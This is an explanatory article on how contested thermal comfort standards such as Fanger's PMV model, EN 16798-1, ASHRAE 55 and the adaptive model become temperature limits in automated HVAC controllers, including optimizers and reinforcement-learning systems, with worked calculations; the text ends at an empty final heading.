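# How disputed standards of thermal comfort become limits in automated building control

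## Comfort limits and the controllers that hold them

Software now runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) of many buildings, usually to save energy and keep people comfortable. Comfort is harder to measure than energy use because it is a state of mind, so engineers give the software a substitute, typically a lowest and a highest permitted temperature, together called the comfort band. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what those limits should be based on.

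An engineer sets an office's controller to use as little energy as possible while keeping the room between 23 and 26 °C. On a summer afternoon, the controller saves electricity by letting the room warm up and then holding it just below 26 °C. Both 24.5 °C and 25.9 °C are within the limits, but staying at 25.9 °C takes less cooling. The upper limit therefore matters much more than the lower one to the people working there, and it is fair to ask where it came from.

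The pair appears in a European standard, EN 16798-1. Olesen, an emeritus professor at the Technical University of Denmark, reproduces the standard's table in an overview of comfort standards. The range there applies to people doing sedentary work in light summer clothing, in nearly still air at 60% humidity, and it allows for up to 10% of them being dissatisfied. The controller stores the two numbers without these conditions.

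### The layers of building control

The lowest level of a control system consists of sensors, which measure temperature, airflow, duct pressure and often carbon dioxide. The next level consists of local loops. A loop compares a measured temperature with a setpoint, the temperature the system should maintain, and moves a valve or damper to reduce the difference, called the error. The simplest loop is the on/off thermostat. It switches on and off at slightly different temperatures because constant switching wears out equipment, so the room temperature swings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites design guidance that puts the swing at 1.1 °C or more. Most HVAC loops keep the temperature steadier by moving the valve in proportion to the error and adding a correction that builds up for as long as the error lasts.

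The supervisory layer chooses the setpoint for each local loop, and in many buildings that layer is just a timetable. One facility in the same review heats its rooms to 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 am to 10 pm and lets them fall to 60 °F (about 16 °C) overnight. The smallest area the supervisory layer can control separately is a zone, so everybody in a zone gets the same setpoint. In the review's reference building, a Canadian college, one air-handling unit serves seven zones: six classrooms and an office area.

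More advanced supervisors replace the timetable with an optimizer, and some adjust individual equipment settings rather than only the temperature setpoint. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study in simulated buildings, the controller reads the zone temperatures, comfort bands, weather and plant sensors every five minutes. It then sets the supply-air temperature, duct pressure, share of recirculated air, hot-water temperature, pump pressure, and each zone's damper and reheat valve.

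"Autonomous" covers all of this, but the word can mislead, because a fixed schedule runs unattended without making any decisions. Model predictive control (MPC) does make decisions. It uses a mathematical model of the building and a weather forecast to compute the cheapest plan for the hours ahead, applies the first step, and then computes a new plan. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this repeated planning. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator because a real building would take far too long, and adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward that falls with energy use and with time outside the band.

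Some of these controllers have run real plants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials by Luo and colleagues on cooling systems, with savings of 13% at a mixed-use commercial building and 9% at a university campus. The learned program only recommended setpoints for the existing controllers to track, and the building's ordinary operating sequence took over whenever the program had no safe action to take. Wider use has been slow, and *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (2026) reports that practitioners and vendors blame the labour of commissioning each building and integrating the software with its equipment.

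These methods usually take the comfort band as an input. An optimizer works out how to hold 23 to 26 °C cheaply, and a better optimizer will find more ways to use the leeway within that band.

Engineers can give the controller the comfort band as either a hard or a soft constraint. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly. Under a hard constraint, the controller minimizes energy use but may not breach the limits to save more. Under a soft constraint, it minimizes energy use plus a weighted penalty for every degree outside the band, so it can let the room reach 26.4 °C if the energy saved outweighs the penalty. Even under a hard constraint, a room can leave the band when the equipment can't keep up. If the chiller is too small for the heatwave, the room will pass 26 °C whatever the program specifies.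 In the paper's simulated house, which had heating but no cooling, every controller with hard limits left the band at some point.

### What the band stands in for

ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose Standard 55 is among the oldest comfort standards, defines thermal comfort as the "condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal ...". Comfort in the same room can therefore vary from person to person, and for one person between morning and afternoon.

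The physical side is better understood. How warm people feel depends mainly on the heat balance of their bodies, and ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the current edition of the international standard ISO 7730, works from six inputs. Four belong to the room:

- air temperature
- radiant temperature, meaning the warmth or cold of the surrounding surfaces
- air speed
- humidity

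The other two, clothing insulation and the body's heat production, depend on the person. Clothing insulation is measured in clo. Trousers, a long-sleeved shirt and a jacket come to about 1 clo, and summer office wear to about 0.5 clo. Heat production is measured in met, with 1 met for someone sitting quietly and 1.2 met for ordinary desk work.

A typical wall thermostat measures air temperature, which is only one of the six factors that affect thermal comfort. ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, a guide for building owners and occupants, states in capitals that thermostats are not proxies for comfort. Standards partly address this by using operative temperature, which combines air and radiant temperature. These are often close in the middle of a well-insulated building, but they differ beside a large sunlit window, where someone may be hot while the thermostat across the room reads 25 °C.

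Ordinary building sensors don't measure clothing or activity, yet these can change the comfortable temperature by several degrees. One of ASHRAE's case studies describes an air-conditioned office in summer whose workers are assumed to be fairly active (1.7 met) and heavily dressed (1.05 clo). The office is kept cooler than it needs to be to suit these assumptions. It complies with the standard, although anyone there in lighter clothes is probably cold.

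Researchers ask people how they feel, usually on a seven-point scale of thermal sensation: cold (−3), cool, slightly cool, neutral (0), slightly warm, warm, hot (+3). A vote on this scale does not show whether the person minds the sensation. Preference is a separate measure of whether someone would like to be warmer, cooler or as they are. Acceptability is a weaker standard, since people accept many conditions they would not choose. Comfort is defined in terms of satisfaction, and the 10% in the European table is supposed to be the share of people who are dissatisfied.

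Developers of comfort models have mostly measured thermal sensation and inferred satisfaction from it. The customary rule counts people who give one of the three middle votes, from "slightly cool" to "slightly warm", as satisfied and everyone else as dissatisfied. In *Evaluating assumptions of scales for subjective assessment of thermal environments*, Schweiker, André and colleagues (2020) traced the rule to what appears to be its origin, a study of one male subject who began to feel discomfort at "slightly cool" and "slightly warm". The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger cited that study when he built the model behind the standards. Researchers who later developed a rival model, with limits that follow the weather, used the same rule and cited Fanger.

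There are good reasons to doubt that people prefer to feel thermally neutral. Humphreys and Hancock (2007), in *Do people like to feel 'neutral'?*, asked people at university lectures and in their homes how they felt and how they would have liked to feel. In 57% of 868 comparisons, the desired sensation was something other than neutral. In a similarly titled analysis of two large field databases, *Do people like to feel "neutral"?*, many respondents who wanted no change did not feel neutral at the time. People also interpret the scale labels differently. Schweiker and colleagues collected 8,225 questionnaires in which students from 26 countries placed the labels along a line. Only some of the responses fitted the usual assumptions about the scales, and interpretations varied with climate, season and language. In earlier work that they cite, Arab students translated "cool" with a word meaning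 mild or moderate.

A controller's measured success can depend heavily on which votes count as comfortable. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) tested three ways of estimating a group's comfort and gathered 697 sensation votes after the controller had acted. When only "neutral" counted as comfortable, none of the three methods averaged above 70%. When the middle three votes on the scale counted, the same responses put all three methods above 86.5%, with the best at 98.4%.

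### How 23 to 26 °C reaches the controller

The number comes from laboratory experiments. Fanger combined the responses of about 1,300 subjects at universities in the United States and Denmark with equations for the body's heat balance. The result, detailed in the next section, is a predicted mean vote (PMV) for a large group and, derived from it, a predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD). The average hides differences between individuals. The experimenters also controlled clothing, which offices do not. Schiller's *Comparison of Measured and Predicted Comfort in Office Buildings* reports on 304 workers in ten San Francisco Bay Area offices in 1987. At around 22.5 °C their clothing averaged 0.55 clo, close to the European summer assumption, but it ranged from 0.23 to 1.14 clo (the low figure was probably a form filled in wrongly).

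To turn a formula with six inputs into a range of temperatures, a standard has to fix the other inputs. For summer, EN 16798-1 assumes 0.5 clo, 1.2 met, air moving at less than 0.1 metres per second and 60% humidity. A standard also has to set how much dissatisfaction to permit, and EN 16798-1 has four categories for this. Category II, the normal level of expectation, keeps PMV within ±0.5 and PPD below 10%, which gives a range of 23 to 26 °C. Category I, for occupants with special needs, gives 23.5 to 25.5 °C. Category IV permits PPD of up to 25% and gives 21 to 28 °C. The same model of the human body can therefore produce a range of 2 or 7 degrees, depending on a judgment about what occupants are entitled to expect.

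The standard states its assumptions next to the numbers, and the summary by REHVA, the European federation of HVAC associations, keeps them in a column of remarks. They are easily lost when somebody writing a design brief or a lease picks a category and copies only the range. Olesen notes that the same table is used both to size the cooling plant, from the upper summer value, and to set the range within which the temperature may drift in use. A value chosen to make the chiller big enough can therefore become the temperature at which the building runs every afternoon.

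Even specialists shed the conditions. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that Standard 55 recommends 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, as if it contained two fixed temperatures. ASHRAE's guide insists that the factors in the standard are ranges and not specific values, and that the air temperatures found in building codes are no part of it. (The figures 20 and 24 happen to be the two ends of the European winter range for Category II, which may be a coincidence.)

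When the range is converted to a setpoint, the radiant component of operative temperature tends to be lost because the thermostat measures air temperature. According to the guide, several authoritative publications have misprinted "operative" as "operating" temperature, which practitioners then took to mean air temperature.

The last step is to set the constraint, a lower and an upper bound for each interval of the day. Control researchers generally take these bounds as given. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) defines thermal comfort as keeping the temperature within a predefined band. Liebeskind and colleagues centred their band on 22.5 °C and drew its width at random, from half a degree to three degrees either side during occupied hours. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it also shows that the mathematics works equally well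 with any band, whoever the occupants are and even if there are none.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a controller needs numbers and cannot act on a standard's footnotes. The most serious loss is the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied (PPD). In the standard model, PPD is lowest, at 5%, when the predicted vote is neutral, and it rises to about 10% at the edges of Category II. An optimizer that keeps the temperature just under 26 °C all summer therefore keeps PPD near 10%. On a floor of 200 people, the model would predict about 20 dissatisfied instead of 10, but the controller would record no violation. The constraint also doesn't show when it has gone out of date, for example because the firm has relaxed its dress code or the desks have moved next to the glass.

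There are four competing views on how to set the two limits. One is that a single standard should serve everyone, with limits computed from the body's heat balance and adjusted for clothing and activity. Another is that limits should follow the climate, because people used to warm weather are comfortable in warmer rooms. A more recent view, which arose largely because of cheap sensors and phones, is that a building should learn its limits from the people in it. Some governments take a fourth view and set the limits themselves to save energy or protect health, whether or not occupants would have chosen them.

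## One standard for everyone: Fanger's heat-balance model

Supporters of a single standard argue from physics. A body at a desk in Lagos sheds heat in the same ways as one in Oslo, so two people with the same clothing, activity and surroundings should be comfortable at about the same temperature. ASHRAE makes a similar empirical claim in its engineering handbook, that people from widely different climates and cultures choose very similar temperatures under similar conditions of clothing, activity, humidity and air movement. Someone who likes a warmer room may be wearing less, which a model with clothing as an input already takes into account.

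There is also a strong practical case for a physical model. An engineer has to size a chiller years before there are occupants to survey. The model can still give an answer for any mix of the six inputs, and it shows how many degrees a jacket or a faster fan shifts the comfortable temperature. A landlord and a tenant can write the result into a lease, together with the clothing and activity it assumes, and an inspector can later measure the room to check that it complies. If the firm drops its dress code, an engineer can rerun the same model with the new clothing value.

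Defenders add that many complaints about the standard are really about buildings that ignore it. Olesen cites a 2009 study of 100 office buildings where indoor air averaged 22.9 °C in summer, which was below the recommended summer range and colder than the winter average of 23.4 °C. Workers who are cold in such a building in July have a grievance against whoever set the thermostat, since the standard recommends warmer air.

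### From heat balance to a predicted vote

Fanger's model uses physics to calculate a body's surplus heat, then uses statistics to predict from that surplus how a person would vote on the seven-point scale.

Metabolism releases M watts of energy per square metre of skin. One met is 58.2 W/m², so desk work at 1.2 met releases about 70 W/m². A little of this energy can leave the body as mechanical work, but almost none does in an office. The rest has to escape as heat through the skin and breath. The table below gives each heat loss for someone at a desk in summer clothes (0.5 clo), at 26 °C and 60% humidity, with the air and surrounding surfaces at the same temperature. It uses the expressions printed in *Influence of the Thermal Environment on Occupational Health and Safety*, with mechanical work set to zero.

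| How the heat leaves | Expression | W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour diffusing through the skin | 0.00305 × (5733 − 6.99M − p) | 9.8 |
| Evaporating sweat | 0.42 × (M − 58.15) | 4.9 |
| Moisture in the breath | 0.000017 × M × (5867 − p) | 4.6 |
| Warming the air breathed in | 0.0014 × M × (34 − ta) | 0.8 |
| Radiation to surrounding surfaces | 3.96 × 10⁻⁸ × f × [(tcl + 273)⁴ − (tr + 273)⁴] | 20.7 |
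| Convection to the air | f × h × (tcl − ta) | 23.2 |

Here p is the pressure of water vapour in the air in pascals, ta the air temperature, tr the mean radiant temperature and tcl the temperature of the clothing's outer surface. The factor f, here 1.10, accounts for the surface area that clothing adds to the body, and h rises with air speed. The program has no measurement of tcl, so it starts with an estimate, calculates how much heat would flow through the clothing, and adjusts the estimate until it is consistent with that flow, here at about 30.3 °C.

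The losses add up to 64.0 W/m² and the body produces 69.8, which leaves 5.8 W/m². This is the thermal load, L.

Fanger defines the load as the gap between heat production and heat loss for a person "kept at the comfort values for skin temperature and sweat production", as quoted in *Finding the temperature people actually want*. For someone at a desk, those values are a skin temperature of 33.7 °C and the sweating in the second row of the table. The load is not heat building up in the body, because a real person with a surplus would send more blood to the skin and sweat more, and would soon be back in balance. Fanger assumed that people feel warm or cold according to how far the body has to depart from its comfortable state to regain that balance.

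The statistical part came from experiments. Fanger worked out L for the conditions in climate-chamber tests, plotted the subjects' votes against it, and fitted a formula:

PMV = (0.303 exp(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

For desk work, the bracketed term equals 0.0526. Multiplying it by 5.8 gives a PMV of about 0.31, about a third of the way from "neutral" to "slightly warm". In *Fifty Years of PMV Model*, d'Ambrosio Alfano, Olesen and colleagues (2019) report the same value from a program they wrote to follow ISO 7730.

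The bracketed term gets smaller as activity rises. A surplus of 10 W/m² moves the predicted vote by about 0.5 for someone at a desk but by 0.4 for someone standing in a shop (1.6 met). These numbers summarize how people voted and don't follow from any law of heat transfer. The model is therefore only partly physical, and the part that produces the vote depends on who was in the chamber.

Olesen describes metabolic rate in the standards as a proxy for the kind of activity, not an input to a heat balance. This is hard to reconcile with the published equation, where metabolic rate (M) is the first term of the balance. But it fairly describes practice, since an engineer looks up a value for "typing" in a table instead of measuring the typist's metabolic rate.

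### The people in the chamber

Ralph Nevins and colleagues ran the main American tests at Kansas State University and published their results in 1966. Fanger ran matching tests in Denmark. Subjects sat in nearly still air in a room with controlled temperature and humidity, and rated how warm or cold they felt on the seven-point scale. They all wore the same light cotton shirt and trousers, which provided about 0.6 clo of insulation. When researchers in Hong Kong later repeated the procedure, they kept student volunteers in the chamber for three hours and used each person only once, so that nobody got practice at rating.

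According to Olesen's summary, the seated tests by Nevins and Fanger covered 488 men and 488 women. The men preferred 25.4 °C on average and the women 25.8 °C. This difference is small, but it matters in the dispute over whether offices suit men better. Fanger's comfort equation gives 25.6 °C for the same conditions, a close match that is partly expected because the model was built partly on these people's responses. A separate group of 64, whom Fanger tested with Gunnar Langkilde in 1975, preferred about 25 °C, half a degree cooler than the equation predicts.

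Those 976 seated subjects were part of a larger sample. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) gives the total as 1,396, mainly college-aged students. The other 420 were very probably the students Preston McNall's team tested at Kansas State at higher levels of activity. Fanger needed such data because tests on seated people alone could not show how the bracket changes with M.

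The result for seated people has held up in the laboratory. In 1971 Frederick Rohles and Nevins reported the votes of 1,600 subjects across 160 combinations of temperature and humidity. A regression on those votes gave a comfort temperature of 25.6 °C at 50% humidity, again with clothing of 0.6 clo. They needed that many subjects because people in the same conditions voted so differently.

So the evidence is unusually good on how the average healthy young adult feels after sitting for a long time in assigned clothing in a room with steady conditions. van Hoof (2008), in *Forty years of Fanger's model of thermal comfort*, points out that Fanger meant the model for unchanging conditions in air-conditioned buildings in moderate climates, while engineers want a method for all kinds of people in any building anywhere. How well the model works beyond its intended conditions has to be tested in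 the field, and the largest field test, by Cheung and colleagues, found that PMV matched individual votes only 34% of the time.

### Why some people are always dissatisfied

PMV is an average, and an average of zero does not mean that everybody feels neutral. To estimate how many people are unhappy, Fanger applied the customary rule, under which anyone outside the three middle votes is dissatisfied, and fitted a second curve:

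PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

When PMV is 0, the exponential equals 1 and PPD is 100 − 95, or 5%. (The constants are easy to get wrong. d'Ambrosio Alfano and colleagues print the first as 0.3353, which would make PPD 45% at a PMV of 1, where the correct figure is 26%.)

The 5% reflects the spread of votes. Suppose that votes in one room follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.77 points, and that people are dissatisfied when their vote is above 1.5, halfway between "slightly warm" and "warm", or below −1.5. When the average vote is zero, about 2.5% of people fall beyond each cut-off. If the room warms until the average is 0.5, the warm group grows to about 9.6% and the cold group shrinks to less than 0.5%. The total is about 10%, close to the 10.2% that Fanger's formula gives. This simple calculation closely matches his curve up to a PMV of 1. It also shows that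 no setpoint can get below 5%, because any change that helps people who are too warm harms those who are too cold.

The PPD curve is flat near neutral and steep further out. For desk work in summer clothes, PMV changes by about 0.31 per degree. Moving one degree away from neutral raises PPD from 5% to 7%, two degrees to 13% and three degrees to 23%.

### One room, four people

The model's ability to handle any clothing and activity is its main selling point, and it is worth seeing how much those two inputs matter. d'Ambrosio Alfano and colleagues list PMV values from the tables in the 2005 edition of ISO 7730 for several temperatures. Drawing a straight line between those values gives the temperature at which each kind of person should feel neutral, and the vote each would give in the same room at 24 °C. (The last vote needs the line to run slightly past the listed values.)

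| Clothing | Activity | Neutral temperature | PMV at 24 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 clo (light summer clothes) | 1.2 met (desk work) | 25.2 °C | −0.38 |
| 0.5 clo | 1.6 met (standing and walking) | 23.6 °C | +0.11 |
| 1.0 clo (suit or winter clothes) | 1.2 met | 22.0 °C | +0.45 |
| 1.0 clo | 1.6 met | 19.6 °C | +0.77 |

The neutral temperature moves by 5.6 °C, although the room has not changed. Clothing alone accounts for 3.2 °C at a desk, which is more than the width of the 23 to 26 °C band.

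A controller with that band in effect applies the first row to everybody. A colleague in a suit has a neutral temperature of 22.0 °C, a degree below the lower limit, so every temperature the controller may choose is warmer than neutral for them. If the controller saves energy by holding the room just under 26 °C, the suit wearer's PMV is about +0.9 and their PPD is around 22%.

Some control researchers have the program calculate PMV continuously instead of using temperature, but this doesn't solve the problem. If clothing and activity are constants in the code, the air is still and humidity has only a small effect, PMV is little more than operative temperature on a different scale. The improvement comes from measuring radiant heat, while clothing and activity are still guesses.

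ASHRAE's handbook puts the error in clothing values at about ±20% when someone finds a close match in its tables, and ±25% when they add up the values for separate garments. At 0.5 clo, a 20% error is equivalent to about 0.6 °C. For light office work, activity figures are accurate enough for most engineering purposes. A day spent half typing, a quarter filing and a quarter walking about averages roughly 1.26 met. For heavy or poorly defined work, the error can reach 50%.

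The handbook now covers clothing well beyond Western office wear. A sari with blouse and underskirt has an insulation value of 0.74 clo, a Chinese qipao 0.42, and a Kuwaiti man's full outfit with headdress 1.36, which is warmer than a business suit at 0.96. This supports the case for one model, because the same equation can serve all these people once someone has measured their clothes. Running a building in Kuwait on the European summer range leaves out this adjustment for local clothing.

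Standard 55 includes a partial remedy, a curve that estimates typical clothing from the outdoor temperature at six in the morning. A program can easily look up the estimate every day, but it is still one value for the whole building.

### How PMV becomes a category and a temperature

ISO 7730 has the first three of the four European categories under different names. The temperatures below are the European ranges Olesen lists for offices, assuming clothing insulation of 1.0 clo in winter and 0.5 clo in summer.

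| ISO 7730 | EN 16798-1 | PMV within | PPD below | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | ±0.2 | 6% | 21–23 °C | 23.5–25.5 °C |
| B | II | ±0.5 | 10% | 20–24 °C | 23–26 °C |
| C | III | ±0.7 | 15% | 19–25 °C | 22–27 °C |
| none | IV | ±1.0 | 25% | 17–26 °C | 21–28 °C |

The comfortable temperature range depends on activity. For department stores, where staff stand and walk, d'Ambrosio Alfano and colleagues give the Category II limits as 16 to 22 °C in winter and 21 to 25 °C in summer.

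ASHRAE 55 has one general requirement for mechanically conditioned spaces, a PMV between −0.5 and +0.5, which corresponds to a PPD of up to 10%. Its stated aim has been for at least 80% of occupants to find the room acceptable. The usual explanation for the difference is that 10% of people may be dissatisfied because their whole body is too warm or too cold, and another 10% because part of it is. A draught on the neck, a cold floor or a large cold window can make people uncomfortable even when the room's average temperature is right. Standard 55 therefore sets separate limits for these local effects, such as a floor temperature between 19 and 29 °C and an air temperature difference of no more than 3 °C between the ankles and head of a seated person. A controller that reads one wall sensor per zone cannot detect any of them.

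When occupants can't control the operative temperature, the standard also limits how much it may change, to 1.1 °C in 15 minutes and 2.2 °C in an hour. An optimizer that pre-cools a building while electricity is cheap could stay inside the comfort band all day and still break this rule, unless the engineer adds it as a constraint.

Cheung and colleagues report that ASHRAE removed PPD from the 2017 edition of Standard 55 because field studies had found only a weak link between predicted and actual dissatisfaction. Yet the American standard kept the ±0.5 limit, whose main justification had been keeping PPD near 10%.

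### Whether two inspectors get the same answer

The best argument for a physical model is that its results are repeatable. D'Ambrosio Alfano and colleagues tested this by running the conditions at the ends of the European ranges through the ASHRAE Thermal Comfort Tool, their own ISO program, and a set of web and phone apps.

The two official methods disagree. At 23 °C, the bottom of the Category II range for a summer office, the ISO tables give a PMV of −0.69 and ASHRAE's tool gives −0.45. The ASHRAE value is within ±0.5, but the ISO value is well outside it, with a PPD of about 15%. At 26 °C, the top of the range, the ISO and ASHRAE values are +0.24 and +0.46. For shop staff at 25 °C they are +0.36 and +0.72, which correspond to Category II and Category IV.

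Both programs solve the same equation, but the ISO method adds the air movement that people create by moving about, while ASHRAE's tool uses the air speed as entered. When the researchers entered the adjusted speed in ASHRAE's tool, the results agreed. The fault is in the instructions, not the theory, and it can be fixed. Until it is, a contract that specifies a PMV should also name the program.

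The apps were worse. Several left out radiant temperature or clothing, one did not run, and one rated an office at 23 °C as "hot". Only a web tool from Lund University fully followed the ISO procedure.

Even when instruments meet the ISO accuracy standard, measurement uncertainty in a single input can shift PMV by 0.2 or 0.3. Category A permits only 0.2 either side of neutral, so an inspector can't reliably certify a building at that level. PMV also varies at the same operative temperature, depending on whether the air or the surfaces are warmer. At 27 °C, it ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, which moves the room's category from II to IV.

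Despite these limitations, an auditor can still use the model to check whether an office is roughly in the normal range. But the limits are less exact than they look. An optimizer will treat 25.9 °C as compliant and 26.1 °C as a violation, even though the model behind the limit isn't precise enough to distinguish them.

### The editions in force

ISO published the fourth edition of ISO 7730 in September 2025, replacing the 2005 edition. It has a corrected calculation program and no longer prints tables of PMV values because, according to ISO's final draft, most people now use a program. Correct results therefore depend more on the software. The committee also moved the sections on long-term evaluation, adaptation and diversity to a technical report, ISO/TR 23663, leaving the standard closer to Fanger's model alone. The standard covers healthy men and women. It refers readers elsewhere for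 people with disabilities and for national or geographical differences, which it calls important, especially in spaces without air conditioning.

The current edition of the American standard, ASHRAE's *Thermal environmental conditions for human occupancy* (2023), simplified the rules for determining a satisfactory environment and for documenting compliance. Two addenda followed on 31 August 2026, both about questioning occupants. In the first, ASHRAE (2026) suggests an optional survey question on "thermal disposition", meaning whether people usually feel colder or hotter than others. The answers could show who would benefit from a desk fan or heater, or from a different seat. The question leaves the limits unchanged, but by suggesting it ASHRAE acknowledges that one range will not suit everyone.

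The second addendum, also from ASHRAE (2026), changes how many people must answer a survey. The old rule required a response rate above 35% in larger buildings. The new minimum is n = 96 / (1 + 95/P), where P is the number of people the survey is meant to represent. A building with 1,000 occupants now needs 88 replies, whereas a survey sent to all of them used to need more than 350. A building with 40 occupants needs 29 instead of 15. The formula aims for a margin of error of ten percentage points in the worst case, when opinion is evenly split. If 10% of occupants are dissatisfied, the margin is nearer six points, so a minimum-size survey could easily give a result anywhere from 4% to 16%. That is precise enough to identify a badly run building, but not to distinguish Category II from Category III.

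EN 16798-1 dates from 2019 and is under revision. BSI's *Revision of EN 16798-1 Energy performance of buildings* shows a plan to split it into five parts. A related international standard, ISO's *Energy performance of buildings*, has a draft part on thermal comfort that will replace a 2017 document. The resulting numbers may not bind anyone directly. REHVA noted that the draft of the current European standard required no particular criteria and left that choice to national regulations or each project's specification.

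## Limits that follow climate and custom: the adaptive model

In Fanger's experiments the researchers chose both the clothes and the temperature, but in most buildings people have some control over both. They take off a jacket, open a window, switch on a fan or, in some countries, sleep through the hottest part of the day. Supporters of the adaptive model argue that these habits change the temperature at which people are comfortable. Expectations also change it, since someone who has always worked beside an open window does not expect 23 °C in July. Habits and expectations vary with the weather, so on this view the comfort band should too.

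In 1973 the British researchers Fergus Nicol and Michael Humphreys described comfort as a self-regulating system, in which people who become uncomfortable do something about it. Humphreys then looked for the effect in other people's surveys. Across 36 field studies, occupants were comfortable at indoor temperatures that spanned more than 13 K (a difference of 1 K equals a difference of 1°C), as de Dear and Brager recount in *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference* (1998). Humphreys's 1978 analysis drew on more than 30 surveys with over 200,000 records, according to Yao, Zhang and colleagues in *Evolution and performance analysis of adaptive thermal comfort models* (2022). In free-running buildings, those with no heating or cooling on, the comfortable indoor temperature rose linearly with the average outdoor temperature for the month.

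Fanger's equation could explain all of this, since people in warm buildings wear less and sit near fans. To find out whether it did, researchers had to measure all six of its inputs each time they recorded a vote.

### What 160 buildings showed

In the mid-1990s ASHRAE commissioned that test, usually known as RP-884, from Richard de Dear in Sydney and Gail Brager at Berkeley. Brager, then named Gail Schiller, had earlier surveyed the San Francisco Bay Area offices. De Dear and Brager asked other researchers for raw data instead of published results, and used only surveys that paired each questionnaire with readings taken at the same time. They collected about 21,000 votes from 160 buildings in England and Wales, Athens, Pakistan, Bangkok, Singapore, Australia, Canada, California and Michigan. They converted all the clothing estimates to one method, added 0.15 clo for the office chair, and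 recalculated PMV for everyone with the same program.

For each building, they averaged the votes in half-degree steps of temperature, fitted a straight line, and took the temperature where the line crossed "neutral" as the building's comfort temperature. They also separated buildings where a central system set the temperature and occupants had little or no control from those where people could at least open the windows. Too few buildings combined openable windows and air conditioning to form a third group.

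The average vote moved by 0.51 points per degree in centrally controlled buildings and by 0.27 in naturally ventilated ones, so people in the naturally ventilated buildings were about half as sensitive to a change in temperature. In the centrally controlled buildings, the comfort temperatures predicted by PMV were within about 0.1 K of the observed ones, after a correction for the difference between feeling neutral and wanting no change. In the naturally ventilated buildings, the observed comfort temperature rose with the outdoor temperature almost twice as steeply as PMV predicted, even though the calculation included people's clothing and the air speed at their desks.

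Physical adjustments therefore explained about half of the effect. Laboratory evidence counts against acclimatization of the body as an explanation for the rest. Fanger let winter swimmers, workers from a refrigerated storeroom and long-term residents of the tropics choose the temperature of a chamber, and all three groups chose about the same one. De Dear repeated the experiment in Singapore with students used to the heat and got a similar result. These results support the case for a single standard, but they also led de Dear and Brager to rule out acclimatization and attribute the remaining half to expectation and habit.

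An explanation reached by elimination is weaker than one measured directly, because the unexplained difference also includes any error that differs between the two kinds of building. A later study provides some direct support. *Progress in thermal comfort research over the last twenty years*, by de Dear, Akimoto and colleagues, describes how Brager's team compared people with different degrees of control over the windows in a naturally ventilated office in Berkeley. The occupants' responses differed significantly, although their temperatures, clothing and work were the same.

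De Dear and Brager still needed a width for the band. Few of their surveys had asked whether the temperature was acceptable, and in those that had, about 80% of occupants accepted the conditions whether or not those conditions met Standard 55. They therefore used Fanger's PPD curve, in which an average vote of ±0.85 corresponds to 20% dissatisfied and ±0.5 to 10%. Applying the ±0.85 limits to each building's line of votes against temperature gave an average range for 80% acceptability of 6.9 K in naturally ventilated buildings and 4.1 K in centrally controlled ones. The width of the adaptive band therefore depends on the same assumption about dissatisfaction that supports the rival standard, although its centre comes from field surveys.

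### The two formulas

ASHRAE included an adaptive option in the 2004 edition of Standard 55. The comfort temperature is

T_comf = 0.31 × T_out + 17.8

where T_out is the prevailing mean outdoor temperature, an average of daily means over at least the previous seven days and at most thirty. The band extends 3.5 K either side for 80% acceptability and 2.5 K for 90%. The formula applies when T_out is between 10 and 33.5 °C, which puts the comfort temperature anywhere from 20.9 to 28.2 °C. De Dear and Brager had proposed an outdoor index that included humidity, but ASHRAE's committee replaced it with plain air temperature so that practitioners could calculate it more easily.

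Europe's version comes from a separate survey, which covered 26 offices in France, Greece, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom over a year. In the current EN 16798-1, the comfort temperature is 0.33 × T_rm + 18.8, where T_rm is a running mean of outdoor temperature that gives recent days more weight. The Category II range runs from 4 K below the comfort temperature to 3 K above it.

The two slopes are similar, but the European one depends on an assumed sensitivity to temperature. The European researchers had only 1,449 votes from free-running buildings and could not fit a reliable line to each building, so they used the Griffiths method, which calculates a neutral temperature from each vote using a fixed sensitivity. With their value of 0.5 points per degree, someone who votes "slightly warm" at 28 °C would be neutral at 26 °C. De Dear and colleagues point out that Fanger's model implies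 a value nearer 0.29, which would put the same person's neutral temperature at about 24.5 °C.

### One room, two scores

If the outdoor temperature has averaged 25 °C for the past fortnight, ASHRAE's comfort temperature is 0.31 × 25 + 17.8 = 25.55 °C. The 80% band runs from 22.05 to 29.05 °C and the 90% band from 23.05 to 28.05 °C. A room that stays at 28 °C for an eight-hour working day is inside both, but only 0.05 °C below the top of the 90% band. Under the European formula, the Category II range is 23.05 to 30.05 °C, so the same room is 2.05 °C below the upper limit.

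Under the fixed summer limit of 26 °C, the room is 2 K too warm throughout the 8-hour day. Researchers often score a controller in kelvin-hours (K h), the number of degrees outside the band multiplied by the number of hours, so this day scores 2 × 8 = 16 K h. It scores 0 under the adaptive band, although the temperature, the people and the energy bill are the same.

Fanger's model gives the room a PMV of roughly +0.9 for someone at a desk in summer clothes and still air, and predicts that about 22% of people would be dissatisfied. The equation already allows for a fan or lighter clothing, so the disagreement is about people who feel better than it predicts even when it accounts for the fan.

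The software only has to recalculate the two bounds each day from weather records. If a heatwave lifts the outdoor mean from 25 to 30 °C, ASHRAE's band rises by 1.55 K over the following week or more, so the controller cools less when cooling costs most. *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model* (Parkinson, de Dear and Brager, 2020) cites simulations of a standard office in three American cities, where each extra degree between the heating and cooling setpoints cut annual HVAC energy by roughly 7 to 15%.

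### Why the rule stops at the air conditioner

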